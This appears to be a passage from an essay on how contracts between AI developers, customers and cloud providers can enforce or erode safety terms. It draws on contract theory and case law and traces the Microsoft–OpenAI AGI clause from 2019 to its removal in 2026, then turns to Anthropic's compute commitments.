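If a developer has an unwritten understanding with one cloud provider and then signs with another, its promises to the first become weaker because it has less to lose if that relationship fails. But its threat to leave also becomes more believable, which gives the first provider more reason to keep its own promises. Petersen and Elston, in *Using computational methods to distinguish formal and relational enforcement clauses*, make a similar point about buyers in general: the promise of repeat business disciplines a seller only if the buyer could credibly go elsewhere. Anthropic's large commitments to both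 Amazon and Google could therefore make its unwritten promises to each less reliable and their promises to Anthropic more reliable, but only to the extent that Anthropic can move its work.

The other side can sometimes make a failing promise hold by making the relationship more valuable. In the last row of the table, the promise would hold if s rose from 2 to about 2.64, since 19 × 2.64 is just over 50. A customer who cares about the promise could make up the difference by paying a slightly higher price each year. This costs little when the temptation is modest, but if g is 1,000, s would have to be almost 53, which may be more than the customer can offer.

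### Fairness and a shared understanding

People often cooperate when a purely selfish person would not. One reason is reciprocity in the psychological sense, a willingness to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with harm, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (2004), Brown, Falk and Fehr set up laboratory markets in which employers hired workers over a limited number of rounds. In some markets the experimenters enforced the agreed level of effort, while in others a worker could take the wage and do very little. When effort was enforced, participants mostly made one-off deals and didn't care much whom they dealt with, but many formed long relationships when it wasn't. In these relationships, employers shared the gains generously, workers put in high effort from the beginning, and employers stopped hiring workers who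 shirked.

This supports the self-enforcement condition, since generous pay gave workers something to lose and employers punished shirking by leaving. But the participants knew that the experiment would end, so purely selfish ones should have shirked from the first round. The usual explanation is that some people are fair-minded and selfish people imitate them for as long as a good reputation benefits them. Markets with many possible partners favour this behaviour, but a developer that sells to the Pentagon is not in that kind of market.

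Talking also helps. Frydlinger and Hart cite David Sally's 1995 review of more than 100 studies of social dilemmas, which concluded that communication increased cooperation by 40 percent. They also describe an experiment in which Brandts and colleagues (2016) let participants talk freely under the kind of rigid and flexible contracts that Fehr, Hart and Zehnder had compared. Talking reduced retaliation under flexible contracts enough that both sides earned more than under rigid ones. This weakens the earlier evidence for fixing terms at signing, because real negotiators do talk. Frydlinger and Hart add that other experiments found less benefit, including one in which buyers facing certain competitive conditions used communication to manipulate sellers.

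Even two honest parties can fail to cooperate if they lack what Gibbons and Henderson (2012) call "clarity", a shared understanding of what they have promised each other. Suppose a developer promises to test "thoroughly" and spends four weeks on it, but the customer expected ten. The customer concludes that the developer cheated and stops sharing reports of failures. The developer thinks it kept its word, so it takes this as an unprovoked breach and cooperates less in return. The self-enforcement condition does not prevent this, because neither side chose to cheat.

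A safety promise needs more clarity than most promises because its key words, such as "appropriate" guardrails, are open to interpretation. Before signing, the parties could clarify these words by working through a few past incidents and deciding what each side would have owed the other. They can't do this for dangers nobody has imagined, but they can at least agree on who will report a new danger and how soon the other side must respond.

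### Do written terms support or displace unwritten ones?

Some of Macaulay's businessmen thought that a detailed contract spoiled cooperation because it signalled distrust and encouraged each side to do only what the text required. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) gave a different reason for the same worry. Their economic model showed that a good enough formal contract can make an informal one impossible, because parties who break their word can still do well under the formal one.

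Take-or-pay terms show how this could happen. Suppose a cloud provider gains 5 a year from its relationship with a developer, none of it guaranteed. If breaking an unwritten promise would gain the provider 50 but lose it 95 in total from the relationship, it keeps the promise. Now suppose a take-or-pay clause guarantees it 3 of the 5 whatever happens. Breaking the promise would then lose it only 2 a year, or 38 in total, which is less than the 50 it would gain, so it breaks the promise. By securing the payments, the clause has removed most of the developer's informal power over the provider.

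Formal terms can also reduce the temptation to break a promise. If a penalty in the same contract cut the gain from breaking the promise from 50 to 30, the provider would keep its word, since 38 is more than 30. At δ = 0.95, a written term strengthens an unwritten promise only if it lowers g by more than 19 times as much as it lowers s. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy likewise found cases in which neither kind of contract works alone but a combination does.

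Evidence from real firms is more encouraging than the pessimistic models. *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (Poppo and Zenger, 2002) studied purchases of information services and found that managers who used more customised contracts also relied more on relational governance, and that the combination went with better performance. However, some managers may simply take more care over both, so the study can't establish that better contracts caused better relationships.

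Petersen and Elston have begun to measure formal and relational enforcement terms on a much larger scale. They collected 10,174 contracts issued by Danish local and regional governments between 2021 and 2025, and used a large language model to classify the enforcement clauses in a random sample of 500. They counted terms on penalties, liability and termination for breach as formal. Relational terms included possible extensions, chances to fix failures, and room for renegotiation. Of the enforcement terms, 82.0 percent were formal, 15.6 percent relational and 2.3 percent both.

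In theory, contracts should have more relational terms where quality is hard to measure or where the supplier must make large investments that have little value elsewhere. Petersen and Elston found almost no sign of either effect. The difficulty of measuring quality explained about 0.3 percent of the variation in the balance between formal and relational terms, and specialised investment explained practically none. If other governments draft contracts the same way, they will probably put standard penalties into an AI contract whether or not the penalties suit the risks.

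But these results are preliminary, because Petersen and Elston haven't yet finished checking the model's classifications against human ones. Counting clauses also misses unwritten understandings. The study doesn't test whether formal terms support or displace relational ones, which Petersen and Elston leave for later work.

### Guiding principles in a binding contract

Frydlinger and Hart propose writing the norms of a good relationship into the formal contract. The parties commit to six principles: loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. Loyalty means treating the other side's interests as comparably important to one's own, and equity means sharing benefits and risks proportionately. The parties first adopt a shared vision and these principles, then negotiate prices and duties to match, and finally agree on regular meetings to keep their expectations aligned.

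The proposal builds on Hart and Moore's theory that people retaliate when they get less than they feel entitled to. Suppose an unforeseen flaw makes a model risky to release. A delay would cost the customer 6 and save the developer 10, but the contract doesn't require the customer to accept one. A selfish customer refuses, and the pair miss a joint gain of 4. The developer felt entitled to the delay and is disappointed by 10. If the developer retaliates by 0.3 for each unit of disappointment, the customer loses 3, which brings the total loss to 7.

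In a standard economic model, the developer would pay the customer 8 to accept the delay, and both would be better off. Frydlinger and Hart doubt that this happens often in practice. People dislike paying for something they think they are already owed, and they treat the demand for payment as extortion.

If the parties had committed themselves to loyalty and equity, the customer might accept 40 percent of the delay, while the developer might think 70 percent fair. They would miss 60 percent of the joint gain, or 2.4. The developer would be disappointed by 30 percent of 10, or 3, which would lead to 0.9 of retaliation. The total loss would be 3.3 instead of 7. The loss is smaller because the model assumes that the principles lead each side to give more weight to the other's interests.

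The best-documented case is a contract for hospital care on Vancouver Island in Canada. In 2008, the local health authority hired a group of doctors under a conventional contract that was unclear about when extra patients would bring extra money. The workload grew, and the authority turned down repeated requests for more paid hours. Some of the doctors eventually refused to admit patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the authority temporarily suspended the hospital privileges of some of them.

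The two sides signed a new contract with guiding principles in July 2018. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the contract had no terms for a pandemic. The number of patients fell by 60 percent, although those who remained were sicker. The doctors reduced their hours, and so their pay, while keeping everyone employed. Both sides credit the principles for this change and say they read them aloud and discuss them before every meeting.

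Smaller examples come from the Netherlands. The facilities company ISS had a contract with the consulting firm Accenture that tied ISS's pay to performance scores. ISS worked hardest while Accenture was measuring, and Accenture gave poor marks for service that met only the minimum. Both companies report that this stopped after they adopted the principles in 2017. When a national wage agreement raised the cost of security guards, PwC, another ISS client, accepted a price rise that it could have refused. The Swedish telecoms company Telia chose Veolia as a supplier partly for its willingness to work this way, and reports lower costs and better quality since then.

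These cases are promising but fairly weak evidence. There are only a few, the companies chose the method themselves, and most of the accounts come from people who had invested in making it work. Frydlinger also helped develop the method, though he did not advise on these deals. The long meetings might have improved matters even without written principles. A laboratory test could separate the two effects, but Frydlinger and Hart rely on interviews in which participants singled out the principles as important.

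Frydlinger and Hart argue for putting the principles into a binding contract even if courts will seldom enforce them, because signing has symbolic force and few companies want to risk an expensive case, however uncertain its outcome. A written text also binds newcomers who missed the original conversations. This seems especially useful with governments, where the officials who reached an understanding may leave long before the agreement ends. However, a party acting in bad faith could threaten to sue over a vague principle to extract a concession.

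Who writes the principles also matters. Frydlinger and Hart cite an experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues (2010) in which participants cooperated more under a rule they had chosen by vote than under the same rule imposed on them. Customers may therefore cooperate less under a policy that a developer writes alone and attaches to every contract than under one they helped to draft, even if the wording is the same.

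Loyalty between the parties is not enough to ensure safety, since both may prefer an early release. A developer and a customer could partly address this by writing the safety of outsiders into their shared vision, much as the Vancouver Island contract's shared vision covered patients. The patients had no part in the negotiations, but both sides refer to the patients' interests when they explain how they settle disputes. However, doctors see their patients every day and have professional duties towards them, while a developer and customer may not know the people an AI model puts at risk.

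### What good faith adds

Courts play some part in relational contracts. The law in most countries includes some duty of good faith, although its meaning varies. In the United States, courts read the duty into the performance of every contract. It mainly restrains a party from abusing discretion the contract gives it, and it does not normally override an express term. Whitford mentions American decisions of 1977 and 1980 that limited an employer's right to dismiss staff. Critics thought these limits inefficient because an employer might find a better replacement.

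English law has no general duty of good faith, but judges have begun to recognise one in some long-term contracts. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court held that the contracts between the Post Office and the people who ran many of its branches were relational and contained an implied duty of good faith. Frydlinger and Hart suggest that written guiding principles could help a court by showing what the parties meant by good faith.

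An evolving commitment is a little more enforceable than its wording suggests. If a contract says only that the parties will "review" a testing period each year, a court is unlikely to choose the new period for them, but it might act against a party that never intended to take the review seriously. The other side would have to prove this, which is difficult if the party attended every meeting and gave a plausible reason for rejecting each proposal.

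The duty may help more when one side has a broad power. Suppose a contract lets a cloud provider suspend service whenever it considers a model unsafe, and the provider also sells a competing model. If it suspends the developer's service just before a major release, the developer could argue that the provider used a safety power to damage a rival. The case would depend on the provider's motive, and the best evidence of that would be in its internal messages.

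## What happens to a closed safety term when both sides can renegotiate?

Courts may restrain a party that abuses a power under a contract, but they rarely stop two willing parties from changing the contract together. A closed term therefore lasts only as long as at least one party wants to keep it. For a price, one party usually will, because a change that helps one side hurts the other. But a change to a safety term may benefit both sides and harm somebody else.

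### Why the parties cannot tie their own hands

A developer and a customer who agree never to amend their testing clause could still sign a later agreement that deletes both the clause and the ban on amending it. In the New York case *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration* (1919), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote, "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." Many contracts require written amendments, and courts now often enforce this requirement, but it only prevents careless changes.

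Even a penalty owed to a third party can be renegotiated. Suppose the parties promise to pay a charity 1,000 if they ever drop the testing clause, and dropping it would later gain them 30. They could offer the charity 10 to give up its claim. The charity gets nothing if they keep the clause, so it will accept if it cares only about money.

### What survives renegotiation

In economic theory, closed terms keep some force even when both sides can renegotiate. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Hart and Moore modelled a buyer and a seller who each invest in a deal and only then learn what the goods are worth and what they cost. A court can tell whether they traded, but not who refused if they didn't. The parties can change the price at any time before delivery.

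Suppose the contract requires the buyer to pay 50 more if the trade happens than if it doesn't:

| Value to the buyer | Cost to the seller | Price after renegotiation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 50 | Both would rather trade at 50 than not trade |
| 80 | 60 | 60 | The seller would refuse 50, so the buyer offers just enough |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | The buyer would refuse 50, so the seller cuts the price just enough |

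When the value is 80 and the cost is 30, the seller wants a higher price and the buyer wants a lower one, but neither can credibly threaten to walk away, so the original price stands. A safety term can survive for the same reason. A developer that dislikes a testing clause can't force the customer to drop it if both know the developer would rather test than lose the sale.

In the model, renegotiation still leaves the seller with too little reason to look for savings. If the seller cuts its cost from 60 to 55, the price also falls to 55 and the seller gains nothing. Hart and Moore found that the parties generally couldn't write a contract that avoided this problem.

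Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey reached a more hopeful result in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (1994). They accepted that parties can't rule out renegotiation but assumed that the original contract could shape it. The contract could set what the parties must do if talks fail, and it could give one side all the bargaining power, for example by making the other side forfeit money for every delay. The side with the power then keeps all the gains from renegotiation, so it invests properly, and a well-chosen fallback position gives the other side the right incentive too. This depends on a court that will order the parties to carry out the original terms when they can't agree on new ones.

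The rule that applies when the parties disagree matters a great deal to them, but it may not save the term. Suppose dropping a testing clause saves the developer 50 and costs the customer 20. If the clause stands until both agree to end it, the developer must pay the customer at least 20. If they split the joint gain of 30 equally, the developer pays 35 and each gains 15. If the clause instead lapses unless both renew it, the customer would have to pay at least 50 to keep a clause it values at 20, so it lets the clause go. The parties drop the clause under both rules, but the customer gets compensation only under the first.

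### A gain of 30 and a loss of 100

Now suppose the same tests protect people outside the deal from an expected loss of 100. Dropping the clause gains the parties 30 but leaves everyone as a whole 70 worse off. The parties will still drop it if they consider only their own interests. They may do so without malice, because each thinks the danger is small or assumes the other has checked.

The clause is more likely to survive if the parties need the consent of a guardian, meaning someone outside the deal who represents the people at risk. How much the guardian cares is then decisive, because the parties can offer it at most 30 to agree:

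| Who must consent besides the two parties | That person's loss if the clause goes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | The parties drop the clause |
| A guardian who bears a quarter of the outside harm | 25 | The parties can pay it between 25 and 30 to agree |
| A guardian who bears all of the outside harm | 100 | The clause stays |

The parties could win the guardian's consent without a bribe, by funding its research or making a concession on another issue it cares about. A legal duty to outsiders makes such trades harder, which is one reason to prefer a regulator or a charity's board to a private company as guardian. A guardian can also be too cautious. If the tests have become obsolete and now prevent a loss of only 5, dropping them would bring a net gain of 25, but a guardian that gets blamed for accidents and never for delays might still refuse.

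Liability to the victims can partly replace a guardian. If the parties expected lawsuits to make them pay 40 of the outsiders' loss of 100, dropping the clause would cost them 10 overall, so they would keep it. This works less well for a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer, because the developer can't pay more than it has.

### When a change binds the parties

Contract law protects a party that agrees to a change under pressure. Under the pre-existing duty rule, a promise to pay more for work the other side already owes isn't binding, because the person promising gets nothing new in return. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen had agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 or $60 each plus two cents per red salmon. Once there, they stopped work and demanded $100 each. The company's manager couldn't find replacements and signed. A federal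 appeals court held that the company didn't have to pay the extra, since the men had promised only the work they already owed.

This rule also defeats honest changes, so lawmakers and judges have relaxed it. Nearly all US states have adopted section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which lets the parties to a sale of goods change their contract without giving anything new in return. But they must act in good faith, and the official comment rules out a change that one side extorts without a legitimate commercial reason. For other contracts, many judges follow section 89 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of US contract law by the American Law Institute. Under that section, a change can bind if it is fair in view of circumstances the parties didn't anticipate.

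In *Angel v. Murray* (1974), a rubbish collector in Newport, Rhode Island, asked the city for another $10,000 a year because the number of homes had grown by 400, far more than usual. The city agreed, and the state's highest court upheld the increase. A developer that needs longer to test a model because of an unforeseen danger would have a similar argument for a new deadline. In New York, a signed written change is binding even if one side gets nothing in return, so the formalities should rarely stop large companies with lawyers.

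A party can also undo a change it accepted under economic duress, which is roughly how the law deals with hold-up. The leading case is *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971). Loral had a $6 million contract to supply the US Navy with radar sets, and Austin made some of the gears. When Loral won a second Navy contract, Austin stopped deliveries until Loral agreed to pay higher prices under the existing order and to give Austin all the gear work on the second contract. Loral asked ten other manufacturers for gears, but none could deliver in time. New York's highest court decided, by four votes to three, that Loral could recover the price increases.

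Loral won because Austin threatened to break its contract, no other supplier was available, and suing Austin over late gears wouldn't have helped Loral meet its obligations to the Navy. A developer might have a similar claim if its cloud provider threatened to cut it off in the middle of a training run unless the developer dropped a safety condition. But if the contract lets the provider leave on 90 days' notice, a threat to give notice is usually lawful, and the developer would probably have no claim. The developer also has to object fairly soon after the pressure ends. If it needs the provider for several more years, it may prefer to stay silent, even though it would lose the right to complain.

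All these rules protect the parties from each other. When both want to end a safety term and each gives something in exchange, the change binds them even if it harms other people, unless it violates a statute or public policy.

### What a court could order after a breach

Even if nobody has amended the term, damages, the ordinary remedy for breach, are a weak deterrent. They put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. Suppose skipping a test saves a developer 8 but creates a 1 percent chance of an accident that causes losses of 1,000, with 50 falling on the customer and 950 on outsiders. The expected harm is 10, so the developer should run the test. But it can expect to owe the customer only 0.5 in damages, which is 1 percent of 50. Before an accident, the customer has hardly any loss to claim. After one, it would have to prove that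 the missing test caused the accident, and many contracts cap liability anyway.

The parties could set a fixed sum for every skipped test. A sum of 9 would deter the developer in this example, but US courts refuse to enforce a sum that is unreasonable compared with the customer's anticipated or actual loss. English courts are somewhat more permissive. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* and its companion case *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the sum was out of proportion to a legitimate interest in performance. It upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park even though the operator had suffered no direct loss. A customer with a real interest in a model's safety might use the same reasoning to defend a larger sum.

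Judges can also order a party to do what it promised (specific performance) or forbid it to do what it promised not to do. They grant these orders only if damages would be inadequate, which should be easy to show when a breach could cause irreparable harm. They are more reluctant when they would have to supervise the work. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket company keep a shop open for the rest of its lease. A prohibition is easier to enforce. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court wouldn't make an opera singer perform but did forbid her to sing for a rival theatre.

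This favours safety terms written as precise prohibitions. A judge could forbid a developer to transfer a model's parameters until an evaluator has signed a report, but would find it far harder to order the developer to test "thoroughly". Either way, someone with the right to enforce the promise has to go to court.

### When outsiders can enforce the promise

In the United States, people outside a contract can normally sue on it only if the parties intended to give them an enforceable right or benefit. It isn't enough that they would have been safer if the parties had honored it. Companies often add a clause saying nobody else gains any rights, and courts usually respect it.

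Even outsiders with enforceable rights may lose them. Under section 311 of the Restatement, the two parties can normally change or cancel a promise to a beneficiary until the beneficiary has relied on it, sued on it or accepted it at a party's request. But the contract can remove this power. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 has broadly similar rules. Giving up the power to change a promise is the nearest that private contract law comes to letting two parties bind themselves for good. A developer and a customer could name an independent safety organisation, give it the right to enforce a testing clause, and provide that they cannot change the clause without its consent.

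The parties have little commercial reason to give an outside organisation a right over the safety term unless someone insists. The organisation would also need access to evidence, money for lawyers and a reason to use its right. If the promise concerns the purposes of a charity, a state's attorney general can usually act for the public. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which made its agreement with Microsoft unusual.

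### How Microsoft came to accept the AGI clause

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of money for computing but that building a product to pay for it would mean "changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI was not obliged to license any particular technology and wouldn't license one if that went against its mission.

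The text of the 36-page contract stayed private until it became an exhibit at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's public charter.

Microsoft seems to have accepted the exclusion of AGI with little resistance. The Information reports that its executives had few reservations in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. GeekWire also describes an email in which Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI".

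This helps explain why such a clause is easy to obtain while the danger it covers is remote, and comes under pressure as the danger becomes realistic. Suppose access to OpenAI's future models is worth 100 to Microsoft. If Microsoft sees a 1 percent chance that AGI will end its access, the clause reduces the expected value of that access by 1. If the chance rises to 30 percent, the reduction is 30, and Microsoft will offer almost that much to remove the clause.

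Microsoft's stake also grew. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at Musk's trial that investing was a "one-way door", because Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. According to GeekWire, he said Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In January 2023 the company's president, Brad Smith, told its board to expect a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Microsoft's executives had been unconcerned in 2019 about the clause that could cut the company off from future models, but it must have seemed much more serious now that Microsoft depended on OpenAI.

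### Who would decide that AGI had arrived

OpenAI presented the clause on its website as a way to protect the public. In November 2023, VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quoted OpenAI's explanation that Microsoft had accepted its request "to leave AGI technologies and governance for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". Once the nonprofit's board decided that OpenAI had reached AGI, the AGI system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms.

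The board was therefore the kind of guardian needed in the earlier example, with a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission. But three of its six members were OpenAI executives. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that he saw no legal obstacle to the board deciding such a question. He warned, however, that Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's interests and that this could lead to a "big dispute".

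Later that month the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. During the negotiations over a new board, Nadella objected to two possible directors because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Even so, Microsoft had some influence over who would decide whether to declare AGI, and it stood to lose the most from that declaration.

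The test for AGI had also changed by then. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's public wording and quotes a December 2024 report about an undisclosed agreement from the previous year. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which came to about $100 billion. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, gives a slightly different account, in which either a board declaration or a profit threshold could put Microsoft's access at risk.

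Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, so the new test probably made the clause more verifiable. But it also made the clause a much poorer safety term, because a dangerous system that earned little wouldn't meet the test and a harmless, very lucrative one would. The profit threshold came from what OpenAI owed its investors. In the account Willison quotes, Microsoft would lose access only when OpenAI could afford to pay them in full.

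### What each side traded in October 2025

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its stated mission and other people's interests as well as its shareholders'. Microsoft supported this in the October agreement. Microsoft's stake in the new company was worth roughly $135 billion, and the new structure removed the old caps on its returns. OpenAI committed to buying an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, the first chance to supply OpenAI with any new computing capacity.

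The two companies rewrote the AGI clause as part of this package. Ticong reports that OpenAI's board previously had sole authority to declare AGI, and that Microsoft couldn't use OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. Under the new terms, an independent expert panel would check any declaration, and Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, the compute thresholds would apply.

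The largest change for safety concerned what would happen after a declaration. The old clause put AGI outside Microsoft's licence. The new one extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032 and included models built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". The panel's decision would still have ended three other things, according to the terms that OpenAI announced:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure's exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through an interface for software developers.
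- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, which would otherwise last through 2030. This covered confidential methods and models meant only for research or internal use, but not the architecture or trained parameters of other models.
- The sharing of revenue between the two companies.

The promise to keep AGI out of Microsoft's commercial licence ended in October 2025, six months before the press reported that the AGI clause was gone. The limit on research rights could still have mattered for safety, because OpenAI's most advanced systems might be internal, but most of what remained of the clause concerned money and exclusivity.

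Two outsiders, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, had some power over this deal because OpenAI couldn't easily restructure a charity over their objections. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with them, according to its *Our structure*. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the resulting agreements led to safety commitments, including a veto for the nonprofit over the release of new models. Microsoft and OpenAI cannot cancel these commitments by amending their contract, because the commitments lie outside it.

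The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, isn't a perfectly independent guardian. It owned 26 percent of the company when the restructuring closed. If dropping a safety term gained the company 15 and caused an outside loss of 100, the Foundation's share of the gain would be 3.9. Directors who gave the outside loss only a twentieth of its full weight would count it as 5 and still refuse, so the shareholding alone needn't corrupt their judgment. The overlap between the two boards is probably a bigger concern. At the time of the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, was also due to sit on the company's board. The Foundation planned to have one more director leave that board within a year.

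### Why both sides wanted the clause gone in April 2026

When OpenAI announced new funding and partners on 27 February 2026, it and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their relationship hadn't changed. Willison quotes the statement's assurance that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached remained the same. On 27 April, the companies announced the amendment that ended the clause.

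The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the immediate cause of the renegotiation was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft worried that this would violate its contract, and Altman and Nadella personally negotiated the changes over several weeks. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google by the time Microsoft gave official permission.

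OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Its revenue-share payments to Microsoft are also capped, at $38 billion according to The Information, as cited by GeekWire. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, but it still runs through 2032, and Microsoft will receive payments through 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology achieves. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI 20 percent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure.

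Both companies said publicly they wanted simplicity, flexibility and certainty. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the change suited OpenAI's plans to win more corporate customers and prepare for a stock-market listing, while Microsoft no longer had to depend on an abstract definition that was hard to prove. The announcement gave no safety reason for ending the clause and mentioned no outsider who had to consent.

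The clause changed as follows over its life:

| Period | How the parties would establish AGI | What AGI would mean for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A definition based on outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Its licence covered only earlier technology |
| 2023 | The nonprofit's board would decide, reportedly with a test of about $100 billion in profits | AGI would fall outside its licence |
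| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an expert panel would verify it | It would lose exclusivity, research rights and shared revenue but keep models and products through 2032 |
| April 2026 | No public procedure | No announced effect on its licence or payments |

### An outsider goes to court

Musk helped fund OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, and his lawsuit tested whether an outsider could undo the arrangement. His 2024 complaint (extracted in HackerNoon's *OpenAI sued by Elon Musk for violating non-profit charter*) quoted the promise on OpenAI's website to exclude AGI from Microsoft's licence. At trial he argued under charitable trust law that OpenAI had broken the terms on which it received donations and that Microsoft had helped. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit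 structure unwound.

Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial the jury decided this in less than two hours and never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The verdict was advisory, but the court dismissed the claims against both companies.

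So the case is no guide to whether the AGI clause created rights for anyone outside the contract. It does illustrate a practical difficulty for outsiders, who may need to act when a deal is announced even though the contract may stay secret for years. Microsoft's lawyer asked Nadella about the 2019 investment, a 2020 licence and the 2023 investment, and he agreed each time that Musk hadn't contacted him to object.

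### Was it ever a safety term?

The best argument that the clause was a safety term is that it would have kept the most powerful systems away from a company with a strong commercial reason to deploy them widely. A nonprofit board with a duty to humanity would have decided what to do with them. If the main danger of AGI lies in who controls it, a rule about control is a safety term.

But the clause as published didn't require OpenAI to test AGI, secure it or delay its release. OpenAI could have cut off Microsoft and then sold the same system itself. The clause also didn't cover dangerous models that fell short of AGI. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, made a related complaint in 2023, telling VentureBeat that OpenAI's focus on AGI ignored the effects AI was already having.

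In 2019 the AGI clause was a governance term with a real, though indirect, safety purpose. By the time its test depended on investors' profits, it served mainly commercial interests, and in October 2025 the parties gave up the part that mattered most for safety. The April 2026 amendment is therefore weaker evidence that companies trade away public protection than headlines about a dead AGI clause suggest. The October agreement is better evidence because OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to AGI in a package that included Microsoft's support for a restructuring, although the attorneys general obtained other safeguards at the same time.

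Removing the clause may have done some good. Under the October terms, verified AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to dispute it. A declaration could be more honest now that the payments don't depend on it. But the companies have lost their main contractual reason to ask outside experts whether AGI has arrived. Exame reports that OpenAI now has no formal obligation to announce AGI, though the October terms, as published, didn't clearly impose one either.

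### What became of the guardrails

OpenAI's April announcement omits "appropriate safety guardrails" and the compute thresholds for Microsoft's own models. It says Microsoft will "continue to have a license" to models and products through 2032, and no longer distinguishes between models built before and after AGI.

The wording may survive in the contract. An amendment normally leaves the rest of an agreement in force, and the companies presented the April text as a summary of an amended agreement. They may have left the guardrails out of the summary because the guardrails had not changed. Or they may have deleted the condition along with the clause that gave it meaning.

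Even if the guardrail condition remains, it is hard to see how it would work. In October 2025 it applied to "models post-AGI", and the panel would have decided when AGI had been reached. If the panel has gone, as Exame reports, either company could dispute whether a given model is covered. A court would then have to decide whether AGI existed before considering which guardrails were appropriate, and it would do so only if Microsoft or OpenAI brought a case.

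## Do compute contracts leave room for a safety pause?

Microsoft and OpenAI put safety conditions into a computing deal and then repeatedly rewrote them. The published terms of Anthropic's compute contracts are mostly financial, and suppliers have little reason to relax them. Those terms would not forbid Anthropic from pausing training because a model looked dangerous, but Anthropic would still have to pay for the computers.

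### What Anthropic owes

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* goes through the deals in the stock-market filing that Anthropic published in October 2026. These are the five largest with a stated amount:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Only on a default |
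| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits such a breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits such a breach, or for capacity it fails to deliver |

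The three cloud minimums are take-or-pay. The Microsoft minimum was only $31.4 billion in the confidential draft that CNA described in September, so the commitments were still growing.

Every way out of the three cloud contracts depends on a failure by the supplier. A danger in Anthropic's own model isn't a supplier failure, so under the reported terms a pause wouldn't reduce what Anthropic owes. The reports describe no acceptable-use rule and no right to suspend on safety grounds. Standard cloud terms usually include both, mainly so that a provider can cut off an account used for spam or attacks, and the full contracts may well include them too.

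Some of the smaller deals are more flexible. Nscale, a data-centre company, bills Anthropic only as it delivers capacity and Anthropic accepts it, and the supply agreement with the chipmaker AMD has no fixed dollar commitment. But according to CNA, about 80 percent of the $518 billion in spending that Anthropic had planned as of September was either non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

### The price of two weeks

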